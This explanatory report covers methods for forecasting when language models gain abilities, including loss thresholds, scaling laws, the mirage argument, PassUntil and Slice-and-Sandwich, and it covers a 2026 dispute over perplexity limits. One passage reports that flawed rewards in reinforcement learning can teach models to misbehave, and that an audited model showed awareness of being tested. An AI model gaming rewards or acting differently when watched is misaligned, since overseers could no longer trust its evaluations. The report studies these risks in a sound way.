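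The 130-fold extrapolation by Bu and colleagues shows how predictable loss can be, but forecasts are less reliable when the models used for the fit are tiny. *Small-Scale Experiments* tested this by fitting to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checking the fit on models of 67 to 134 million, and running the final test on models of 268 million. Reliability depended most on how thoroughly the researchers had tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

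No scaling law was visible with 4 configurations of these settings at each scale, and with 16, suboptimal runs still added too much noise to estimate one. The law appeared with 64 configurations but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The method of counting parameters mattered little by comparison. Reducing the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, but the law was recognisable without this reduction.

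Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the configurations tried came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A forecaster who uses one fixed set of settings will therefore tend to leave the smallest models furthest above their best possible loss. The resulting curve falls too steeply and predicts too low a loss for the large model, which would place emergence too early.

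Poor tuning distorts only the link between compute and loss. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than it should, but if loss determines scores, its score will match that loss, so the model can still help locate the threshold in nats. Lourie, Cho and colleagues assume the link between compute and loss and do not test it in their main experiments. They also warn that small errors compound when a researcher extends a loss curve, even after careful tuning.

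### From nats to parameters, compute and a date

Suppose a forecaster has found a threshold in nats and wants to know how large a model must be to reach it. Snell and colleagues faced this question with Llama 2 and APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the version with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16%. Using the emergence law, which they fitted to finetuned models, they put the threshold about 0.15 nats below that model's loss. To convert this into a size, they used the losses of the Llama 2 series:

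| Parameters | Pretraining loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.75 |
| 13 billion | 1.675 |
| 34 billion | 1.575 |
| 70 billion | 1.5 |

If the amount of training text is fixed, the scaling law simplifies to

*L*(*N*) = *A*/*N*^*a* + *E*

where *E* now includes the loss due to limited text. From 34 to 70 billion parameters, a 2.06-fold increase, the loss falls by 0.075 nats. At that rate, a fall of 0.1 nats takes 2.06 raised to the power 0.1/0.075, or about 2.6 times as many parameters. With the text fixed, compute is proportional to parameters, so it also rises 2.6-fold. Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it lands within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, and at this scale a successful forecast could therefore be wrong by a factor of 2.6 in either direction.

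The curve flattens beyond 70 billion parameters, so each further 0.1-nat drop in loss takes a larger increase in parameters. How much larger depends on the exponent *a*, which is barely determined by four losses. The table below gives three versions of the formula, with *N* in billions. The middle row is the least-squares fit.

| *a* | *A* | *E* | Largest error on the four losses | Parameters needed for 1.35 nats |
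|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.91 | 0.08 | 0.003 nats | 345 billion |
| 0.094 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 0.002 nats | 380 billion |
| 0.15 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.004 nats | 490 billion |

All three match the known losses more closely than the apparent rounding to the nearest 0.025 nats can justify. Snell and colleagues estimated about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from 250 to 500 billion. That interval reflects their uncertainty about the threshold in nats, but not the additional uncertainty in converting nats to parameters.

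A developer would probably enlarge the training text along with the model. Then *E* falls too, and the fixed-text formula overstates the number of parameters required, so the full scaling law is the right one to use. If ι and κ were both 0.3, the part of the loss above ε would shrink as compute to the power −0.15. Reducing it by 10% would take about twice the compute, so a small error in the estimated threshold would still lead to a large error in the estimated compute.

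To turn compute into a date, the forecaster also needs to know how fast budgets and methods improve:

years until the threshold = ln *R* / ln(*g* × *s*)

*R* is the required compute divided by the compute of today's largest model. *g* is the factor by which the compute of the largest runs grows each year, and *s* is the factor by which better software cuts the compute needed for the same result. For a model with 325 billion parameters trained on the same text as Llama 2, *R* is 4.6. If *g* were 4 and software did not improve, the wait would be 13 months, or 11 to 17 months across the interval of 250 to 500 billion parameters.

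Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that software improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of about six each year. With *s* set to 6, the wait drops to about six months. But the two adjustments overlap, because some of the software gain comes from better training text, and changing the text can move the threshold in nats, as it did between OpenLLaMA V1 and V2. The formula is therefore most reliable over short periods in which a developer's methods change little.

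### The dispute over perplexity in late 2026

In November 2026, two leading AI developers had a policy argument about loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress and use it to inform shared safety standards. The essay included OpenAI's loss figures, which AI companies rarely publish. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

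The forecast date for reaching that window depends heavily on which trend is used. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI would need 2.8 years to get from there to 0.70 at the earlier rate, and less than five months at the later rate.

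The acceleration may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the figures may not correct for, and that OpenAI calls the test text small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

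Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's loss curve. It calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan thinks loss tracks capability better than compute does, because methods have improved so quickly. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 to 0.225 nats, far below OpenAI's, but the two sets of figures can't be compared because each company measures loss on its own code.

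Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The Chinese outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心) gives the figures behind this objection in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

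| Model | Pretraining loss (nats, each company's own scale) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 nats would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Equal loss therefore implies equal scores only among models that also had the same training after pretraining. A threshold estimated by few-shot prompting of pretrained models may put emergence too late for the products built on them, because reinforcement learning can lift a model above chance at a loss where the pretrained version would still score at chance.

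Kaplan's other two objections concern limits on loss rather than forecasts. First, developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining. Second, a cap on pretraining would encourage them to put smaller models through more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because flaws in the rewards can teach a model to misbehave. Jiqizhixin reports that Anthropic audited four recent models that were trained together after pretraining, and found less misaligned behaviour in those with larger and stronger pretrained bases. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-scoring model also showed the most awareness of being tested.

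Pachocki favors loss partly because he hopes it will give early warning of abilities that no benchmark has yet detected. The published figures offer little support for that so far. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A loss of 0.76 nats became associated with mathematical discoveries only after a model had reached it and made them.

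## Finer measures that register progress before accuracy does

Pretraining loss is not specific to any one benchmark, and accuracy hardly changes while models are at chance level. Several groups have therefore looked for a score that depends on the benchmark's own questions and improves even while accuracy is flat. Much of this work responds to an argument that accuracy stays flat because of the scoring rule.

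### The mirage argument

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that a model can improve steadily while its accuracy seems to jump. For written answers, the argument runs as follows:

1. The loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly as models grow, for example as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one.
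2. The probability of getting one token right is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. If all *L* tokens must be right, and errors on different tokens are independent, accuracy is that probability raised to the power *L*.
4. For small models the result is so close to zero that a test of ordinary size can't detect it, and the curve looks flat.

Take an answer of ten tokens that must be entirely right.

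| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token (nats) | Expected number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

On 100 questions, a model in the first row would most likely score zero. Yet going from the first row to the second removes three errors per answer. Going from the second to the third removes half as many but adds 49 points of accuracy. The number of wrong tokens is close to what Schaeffer and his co-authors call token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to correct the answer.

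Multiple-choice accuracy has a different problem, in that it doesn't improve when a model moves the right option from a distant third place to a close second. The paper's smooth alternative is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

The independence assumption is false, as the paper acknowledges. Differences between questions also matter. If per-token accuracy is 0.95 on half the questions and 0.05 on the rest, the average is 0.5, but the model gets 30% of ten-token answers right instead of the 0.1% it would get if accuracy were 0.5 on every question.

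### Testing the argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest sizes. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, they found that every model's accuracy was above chance and fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as step 3 implies.

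Schaeffer et al. also found that two scoring rules, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for over 92% of the BIG-bench cases in Wei's list of emergent abilities. This is weak evidence if most BIG-bench results use those rules anyway, since a very common rule would account for most of the jumps even if it did not cause them. In a more direct test, jumps by Google's LaMDA models on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score.

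Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in networks that process images. As networks that reconstruct images grew larger, their error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that every jump in a language model has this cause. The researchers say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

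### What this would mean for forecasting

If the premises hold, a forecaster can extrapolate the loss on the right answers and convert it to accuracy:

accuracy = exp(−*L* × loss per token)

Suppose that models trained with 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP have per-token accuracies of 0.3 and 0.5 on ten-token answers. They get only 0.0006% and 0.1% of whole answers right, so both score near zero on an ordinary test. But their losses are 1.20 and 0.69 nats per token, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.58. If that trend continues, at 10²³ FLOP, a hundred times the larger model's compute, the loss will be 0.23 nats per token and whole-answer accuracy will be about 10%.

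The mirage paper shows that scores for existing models lie on a smooth curve, but it does not forecast the scores of larger models, which is harder. It advises forecasters only that smooth metrics are "probably better" and that anyone who prefers accuracy may need a much larger test.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected to changing the metric. They argued that a smooth score doesn't explain a sudden rise in the score people care about, so they kept the original score and measured it much more finely.

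### Sampling until the model succeeds

Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in each answer, until *r* answers have passed. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated pass rate is

PU = *r* / *K*

Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 on HumanEval.

At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, one success takes 10,000 attempts on average, though it could easily take as few as 250 or as many as 37,000. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 successes, or a million attempts. Getting one success on each of HumanEval's 164 problems would take 1.64 million attempts. If an answer has 200 tokens and each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would use 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on these attempts, about 0.5% of the compute needed to train it on 20 billion tokens. The compute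 for sampling is inversely proportional to the pass rate, so at 1 in 10 million, sampling would take over five times as much compute as training.

With so few successes, the estimate is also too high on average, because an early lucky success gives a very large value of *r*/*K*. With *r* = 1, the average estimate is about nine times too high at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, and less than five times too high at 1 in 100. Because the overestimate is larger for weaker models, progress looks slower than it is. Using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1), with *r* at least 2, would avoid the bias.

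To forecast the pass rate, Hu and colleagues derived what they call a task scaling law. They multiplied the probabilities of the answer's tokens, as in the mirage argument, and assumed that the loss on every token falls towards zero at the same rate α:

PU = exp(−*cN*^−α)

Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

ln(−ln PU) = ln *c* − α ln *N*

The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and ordinary text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the largest model's pass rate in two ways. The first fitted the scaling law to the average over all questions, and the second fitted it to each question separately and averaged the forecasts. For questions with too few successes, they extrapolated the loss on a correct answer and converted it to a pass rate.

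| Test and training data | True pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question | Relative error by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

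The 0.05% deviation highlighted in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the four and is probably partly due to luck. The largest model also used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the next largest.

None of these forecasts uses models below a threshold to predict a model above it. On HumanEval, the small models had already begun to succeed. On one of the easier problems, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the one with 1.5 billion parameters. Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a row of emojis describes, is a standard example of emergence, but the 2.4-billion-parameter model passed only 0.26% of the time. With one attempt at each of the 41 questions, it would most likely have scored zero. The method predicted this pass rate from several even smaller ones, which is still useful because an ordinary test would have shown no progress.

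Hu and colleagues removed nine of the original 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words, such as "it", which even weak models produce by accident. Success on those questions had little to do with model size.

### Curves that accelerate

The law did not fit a group of eight BIG-bench tasks in which the model must infer an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, pass rates grew increasingly faster than the law predicted. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. A forecaster who fitted the law to the small models would have predicted the rise too late, which is more dangerous than predicting it too early when preparing for a harmful ability.

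The mirage argument doesn't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if a task has several steps, and success on each follows the law, then success on the whole task grows at the law's pace or slows down relative to it. Easy steps improve early, and the hardest step eventually limits success on the whole task.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a network contains several mechanisms, or circuits, for the same task. A circuit that starts badly but improves quickly with scale could overtake the one that small models rely on. A curve based on two circuits fitted the data better, but it also had more adjustable constants, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues call their own check of the idea superficial. If the idea is right, even a perfect measurement of small models may describe a circuit that larger models no longer rely on.

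### Why multiple choice resists

PassUntil is no help on multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone often succeeds. The obvious alternative is to use the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, investigated why this smooth quantity is such a poor guide to accuracy. A program that scores a multiple-choice question takes four steps:

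1. Compute the log-probability of the right answer.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options.
4. Count the question as correct if the right option has the largest share.

For each question, they calculated how closely the result of each step tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Step 2 leaves the ranking of models unchanged, so it did not change the rank correlation. After step 3, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and accuracy tracked compute even less closely. The pattern was similar across five model families and the other benchmarks they tested.

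Accuracy depends not only on the probability of the right answer but also on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. Suppose the right one of four options has a probability of 0.4. The model is correct if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 0.6.

A model can even improve a lot on the first measure without learning anything about the subject. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 5% and spreads the other 80% over unrelated tokens. A larger model has learned that the answer must be one of the four letters, so it gives each 25%. The loss on the right letter falls from 3.0 to 1.39 nats, but both models are guessing.

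The Brier score doesn't solve this, because it also uses the shares from step 3. Averaging over many questions doesn't either, because a shift in probability between two wrong options can change the result on one question without an opposite change elsewhere. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues propose forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. Right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They leave open whether such forecasts would work.

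### Using written solutions as a proxy

On free-response problems, the forecaster can measure the probability a small model assigns to a complete written solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, compared this with forecasting directly from compute. They scored models by pass-at-*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate *p*, pass-at-*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If the pass rate is 1 in 10,000, pass-at-*k* is 1% with 100 attempts and 63% with 10,000, so with a larger *k*, scores start to rise at smaller model sizes.

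Their compute law is

−ln(pass-at-*k*) = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

with separate constants for each *k*. They tested it on 128 GSM8K problems with Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Forecasts for the largest model became reliable once the fit included checkpoints with about 1% of its compute, for *k* of 1 or 100. The error then levelled off at around 10% of −ln(pass-at-*k*). For a true pass rate of 2%, an error of that size would put the forecast between 1.4% and 3.0%.

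The fitted constants are a reason for caution about extrapolating further. With one attempt per problem, *E* was about 2, which would cap the pass rate at exp(−2), or 14%, whatever the compute. The Delphi model trained with 10²³ FLOP beat that limit. With many attempts, *E* fell to zero, but lucky guesses can then count as successes. A program that picks random whole numbers from 1 to 100 would almost certainly hit any answer in that range within 10,000 attempts.

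Another of their laws replaces compute with *G*, the average probability of the benchmark's own written solutions:

−ln(pass-at-*k*) = ξ + *K*₀ × (−ln *G*)^κ

On GSM8K, the law's constants were already stable when the fit used only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the exponent κ was stable over only a hundredfold range. The law's forecasts were about as accurate as those from compute, and applying it to a model that doesn't exist yet would require predicting *G* first.

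The benchmark's own solution may also be the wrong text to measure. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, had a leading model write out its reasoning for each question, then measured a small model's loss on that reasoning. Across five benchmarks, a model with a billion parameters had a 75% lower loss on this text than on the benchmarks' own answers. They take this as a sign that the reasoning is closer to the ordinary prose on which small models train. Their score, rBridge, also gives each token a weight:

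token score = −ln(small model's probability) × weight

The weight is the leading model's probability for the token, rescaled from 0 to 1. It is meant to reduce the influence of arbitrary wording and layout choices.

Koh and colleagues took 15 checkpoints each from a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model and tested how well the small model's scores predicted the large model's accuracy after the same amount of training text. The table gives averages over six reasoning benchmarks. *R*² is the share of the variation in the large model's accuracy that the fitted curve explains.

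| Score of the small model | *R*² | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.304 | 3.7 |
| Token edit distance | 0.375 | 3.4 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.194 | 303 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answer | 0.485 | 5.2 |
| Loss on the leading model's reasoning | 0.867 | 1.5 |
| rBridge | 0.874 | 1.4 |

Most of the 303-point error comes from CommonsenseQA, where the fitted curves went far outside the possible range. Token edit distance, the metric that made GPT-3's progress on arithmetic look smooth, was barely better than accuracy. Almost all of the improvement came from measuring the loss on better text, and the weights added little. When the target model had 32 billion parameters, rBridge still had an average error of 1.5 points.

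These errors are small, but Koh and colleagues fitted the curves to the large model's own scores and tested them on checkpoints they had held back. A forecaster waiting for a first above-chance score has no large-model scores to fit. The method is better suited to a developer who already has a large model and wants to compare training data. Koh and colleagues tried this with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, applying curves from one dataset to another without refitting. They predicted 8.22% on GSM8K, where the true score was 8.26%, but 54.3% on CommonsenseQA, where it was 44.6%.

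### Thresholds that a smooth metric does not remove

Snell and colleagues plotted both accuracy and a log-probability score for MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and found a threshold under both. This is direct evidence against the strong version of the mirage argument, in which every jump comes from an all-or-nothing scoring rule. One possible reason, suggested by the four-letter example, is that once a model has learned to answer with one of the listed letters, its log-probability can stay near the value for guessing until it can tell the options apart. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* similarly concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps and leave others.

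Snell and colleagues add that many practical and policy decisions may depend on an all-or-nothing score. A program with one wrong token may not run, even though its token edit distance is small.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a more general objection in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, comparing a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, while the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Anyone who knows to measure height can see success coming. But many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, require a long series of steps to go right, and the steps may be unknown until someone has solved the task.

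In an example from Barak's own research, a network learns to compute a parity, which is whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Its error and loss both drop abruptly during training. The network's weights on the relevant positions grow more gradually, but a researcher can see this progress only if they know which positions are relevant, which is the solution to the problem. Barak thinks that even someone who could forecast a model's loss exactly might be unable to say which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

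## Separating easy questions from hard ones

A benchmark score averages over many questions, so it can stay flat when gains on some questions cancel losses on others. If a model gets 40% of the easier half of a four-option test right and 10% of the harder half, it scores 25%, the same as guessing. A larger model that gets 36% and 14% also scores 25%. According to the mirage argument, flat curves result from the scoring rule. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, attribute them partly to averaging, and argue that forecasters can predict a rise by separating easy questions from hard ones.

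### Two trends that cancel

Wu and Lo tested 56 models from several families on benchmarks known for emergence, and grouped the questions by difficulty. On easy questions, performance improved with scale, then worsened, then improved again, which they call inverted-U scaling followed by steady improvement. On hard questions, performance worsened and then improved (U-shaped scaling). At small scales, the two trends roughly offset each other. The overall score begins to climb when performance on the easy questions stops getting worse.

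For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern known from other neural networks. As a network grows, its error on new examples first falls, then rises around the size at which the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, because it has to fit every quirk in the data. Still larger networks can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother fit, so the error falls again. The resemblance is mostly in the shape of the curve, since large language models usually don't fit their training text exactly and their pretraining loss falls smoothly.

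The proposed cause for the hard questions is a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one but leads to a wrong answer. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) illustrates this with a negated question about beagles. A small model has learned nothing about beagles and guesses. A medium-sized model has learned that a beagle is a type of dog but misses the "not", so it confidently picks the wrong answer. A larger model may account for the negation and answer correctly. Wu and Lo apply the same idea to an MMLU question about heat flow. On such a question, a medium-sized model may have learned which words usually go together in physics texts but not how to work out what happens. It may therefore choose a familiar-sounding wrong option more often than a model that has learned no physics would.

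Wei, Kim and colleagues proposed the distractor hypothesis in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), but they call it speculative and did not test it. They tested Google's PaLM models on eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much compute as any model tested before. Performance now fell and then rose with model size on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. A downward trend can therefore reverse, but a forecaster could not have told from the decline on which tasks it would.

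Two of their other results limit what we can infer about emergence from a U-shape. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the curves U-shaped or flat on all four tasks where scores had still been falling with model size, so the shape depends on the prompt as well as the questions. On several U-shaped tasks, the largest model did no better than the smallest or only reached chance. A recovery from below chance therefore raises the average score but doesn't necessarily mean that the model can do the task.

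### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo turned the two trends into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich, which works as follows:

1. The forecaster picks a cut-off in training compute and keeps only the models below it.
2. For each model and question, the forecaster computes a target-conditioned (TC) Brier score, which depends only on the probability of the right answer.
3. The average of a question's scores over these models measures its difficulty, and the forecaster sorts the questions into three groups.
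4. The forecaster fits a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group's scores, as a function of the logarithm of compute, and one of degree 2 to the hard group's.
5. The forecaster extends both curves past the cut-off and averages them. The forecast lies between the two curves, hence the name.
6. A fitted relation between the TC Brier score and accuracy converts the result into a forecast of accuracy.

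The score in step 2, written so that lower is better, is

TC Brier = (1/*n*) × Σ(1 − *pᵢ*)²

where *n* is the number of questions and *pᵢ* is the right answer's share of the probability that the model gives to the listed options on question *i*. A model that gives four options 25% each scores 0.75², or about 0.56, and a perfect model scores 0.

Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this version ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. This makes the curves smoother, but the conversion in step 6 has to make up for the lost information. For example, a share of 0.4 for the right option scores 0.36 whether or not a wrong option has a larger share. If the forecaster fits the conversion only to models at chance, accuracy hardly varies in the data, so the fit is a poor guide to how score relates to accuracy above chance, which is the range the forecast is about.

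The degree of each polynomial depends on the expected shape of the curve. A parabola has one turning point, which suits a U-shaped curve. The easy curve needs at least two turning points, and a polynomial of degree 5 can have up to four. Averaging the easy and hard groups gives the right total only if the middle group lies about halfway between them.

Wu and Lo tried the method on MMLU, on arithmetic and on Persian-QA, a set of questions in Persian. They measure scale as

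*x* = log₁₀(*C* / 10²¹)

where *C* is training compute in FLOP. Their thresholds for the three benchmarks are 1.5, 1.8 and 2.3, or about 3, 6 and 20 times 10²² FLOP. On all three, the forecasts followed the rise beyond the threshold better than an S-curve fitted to accuracy. This is unsurprising, because flat scores have no trend to extend, whereas the separate groups do.

### What a forecaster would have known

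Wu and Lo set the thresholds by hand, knowing the larger models' scores. A forecaster who has only the smaller models doesn't know whether the rise begins at 3 × 10²² FLOP or at 3 × 10²³, which is what the forecast is meant to predict. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* similarly criticizes the method for relying on retrospective data to set its thresholds and difficulty levels.

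Placing the cut-off at the threshold also gives the method the most favorable data possible. The fit then includes every model up to the point where scores begin to rise, including any whose results on easy questions have already stopped getting worse, so the method mainly has to predict how steep the rise will be. A harder test would fix a rule for the cut-off in advance, then lower the cut-off to a half, a quarter and a tenth of the threshold and record when the method stops forecasting a rise. It would also include benchmarks where scores stayed flat, since testing only benchmarks with a known jump cannot reveal false alarms.

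The curves are another weakness, because high-degree polynomials extrapolate badly. Suppose the models below the cut-off span a 10,000-fold range of compute, and two polynomials of the same degree never differ by more than 0.01 within that range. The table shows the largest possible difference between them beyond it.

| Compute relative to the cut-off | Degree 2 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.016 | 0.075 |
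| 4 times | 0.024 | 0.22 |
| 10 times | 0.035 | 0.62 |

On a four-option test, perfect answers and guessing differ by only 0.56 on the TC Brier scale. At ten times the cut-off, two easy-group curves that look identical on the small models could therefore give opposite forecasts, one that larger models will master the questions and the other that they will do worse than guessing. This is the worst case, and averaging with the hard group halves the effect on the final forecast, but a forecaster would have little reason to trust the easy curve beyond a few times the cut-off.

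The parabola for the hard questions may forecast a recovery partly because of its shape. If scores fall and then level off, the best-fitting parabola will turn upward soon afterwards, even if the true scores stay level.

In an appendix, Wu and Lo test how robust their forecasts are to the polynomial degrees and the cut-off. This is a useful check against a lucky choice of settings. But they vary the settings around values they chose with the complete curves available, so the test cannot show that someone without those curves would have chosen similar values.

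### Could sorting create the pattern?

The method uses the same models' scores to sort the questions and to draw the curves, which can cause regression to the mean. If all the small models are guessing, some questions will have good scores by luck and be labeled easy. Models not used for sorting will score closer to average on these questions, so the "easy" group will seem to get worse just past the cut-off, and the "hard" group will seem to get better.

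Luck of this kind can't explain the main finding, because performance on easy questions improves past the threshold, whereas luck would make it worse. Luck also wouldn't produce a hump among the small models if their errors were independent, since each model would then contribute equally to the sorting.

However, models of similar size may share a bias, and the same sorting can then produce a hump. Suppose the smallest models give all four letters equal probability, many medium-sized models favor the letter A, and somewhat larger models do not. None of the models has learned anything about the subject, and each letter is the correct answer to a quarter of the questions.

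| Models | Probability of A | TC Brier when A is right | TC Brier when A is wrong | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 25% |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 25% |

Sorting by average score will label the questions with answer A as easy and the rest as hard. Performance on the "easy" questions improves and then worsens, while performance on the "hard" ones worsens and then improves, and overall accuracy stays at 25%. This reproduces the whole pattern below the threshold without any double descent, distractor task or difference in difficulty. Only the later improvement on easy questions would require real skill.

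Wu and Lo did not find the pattern on control tasks, even though they sorted those questions by difficulty in the same way. This counts against the idea that sorting always creates the pattern. The evidence would be weaker if small models already did well on the control tasks, because real differences in difficulty would then outweigh any shared bias.

They also found accuracy near zero on the hardest groups of questions, which is too low for independent guessing. If 30 models each guessed independently on four-option questions, their average accuracy on the tenth of the questions with the fewest correct answers would be about 12%. Accuracy near zero means that the models tend to make the same mistakes. Distractor tasks would cause this, but so would a shared preference for certain answer letters.

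Two changes to the procedure would help separate these explanations. A researcher could sort the questions using half the models at each scale and draw the curves using the other half, which would remove the effect of independent luck. They could also shuffle the answer options and average over several orders, which would remove most of the effect of a preference for particular letters. If the hump survived both changes, it would be much better evidence that small models' results signal the coming rise.

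Slice-and-Sandwich also works only on multiple-choice tasks, because the TC Brier score needs a list of options. Wu and Lo discuss this limitation for tasks scored by exact string match, where a model must write the answer itself. Other researchers have used pass rates to sort questions by difficulty on such tasks.

### Grouping questions by how they scale

OpenAI sorted questions by difficulty before Wu and Lo did. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, divided the others into six groups based on how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Regression to the mean may have contributed to that miss, since some problems will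 have landed in the easiest group because small models were lucky on them.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance developed this into a more general method in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. Their method, Clustering-On-Difficulty, groups questions by how their scores change as models grow, so two questions that are equally hard for one model can end up in different groups. They trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model, which took about 27 times as much compute to train as the largest of the eight.

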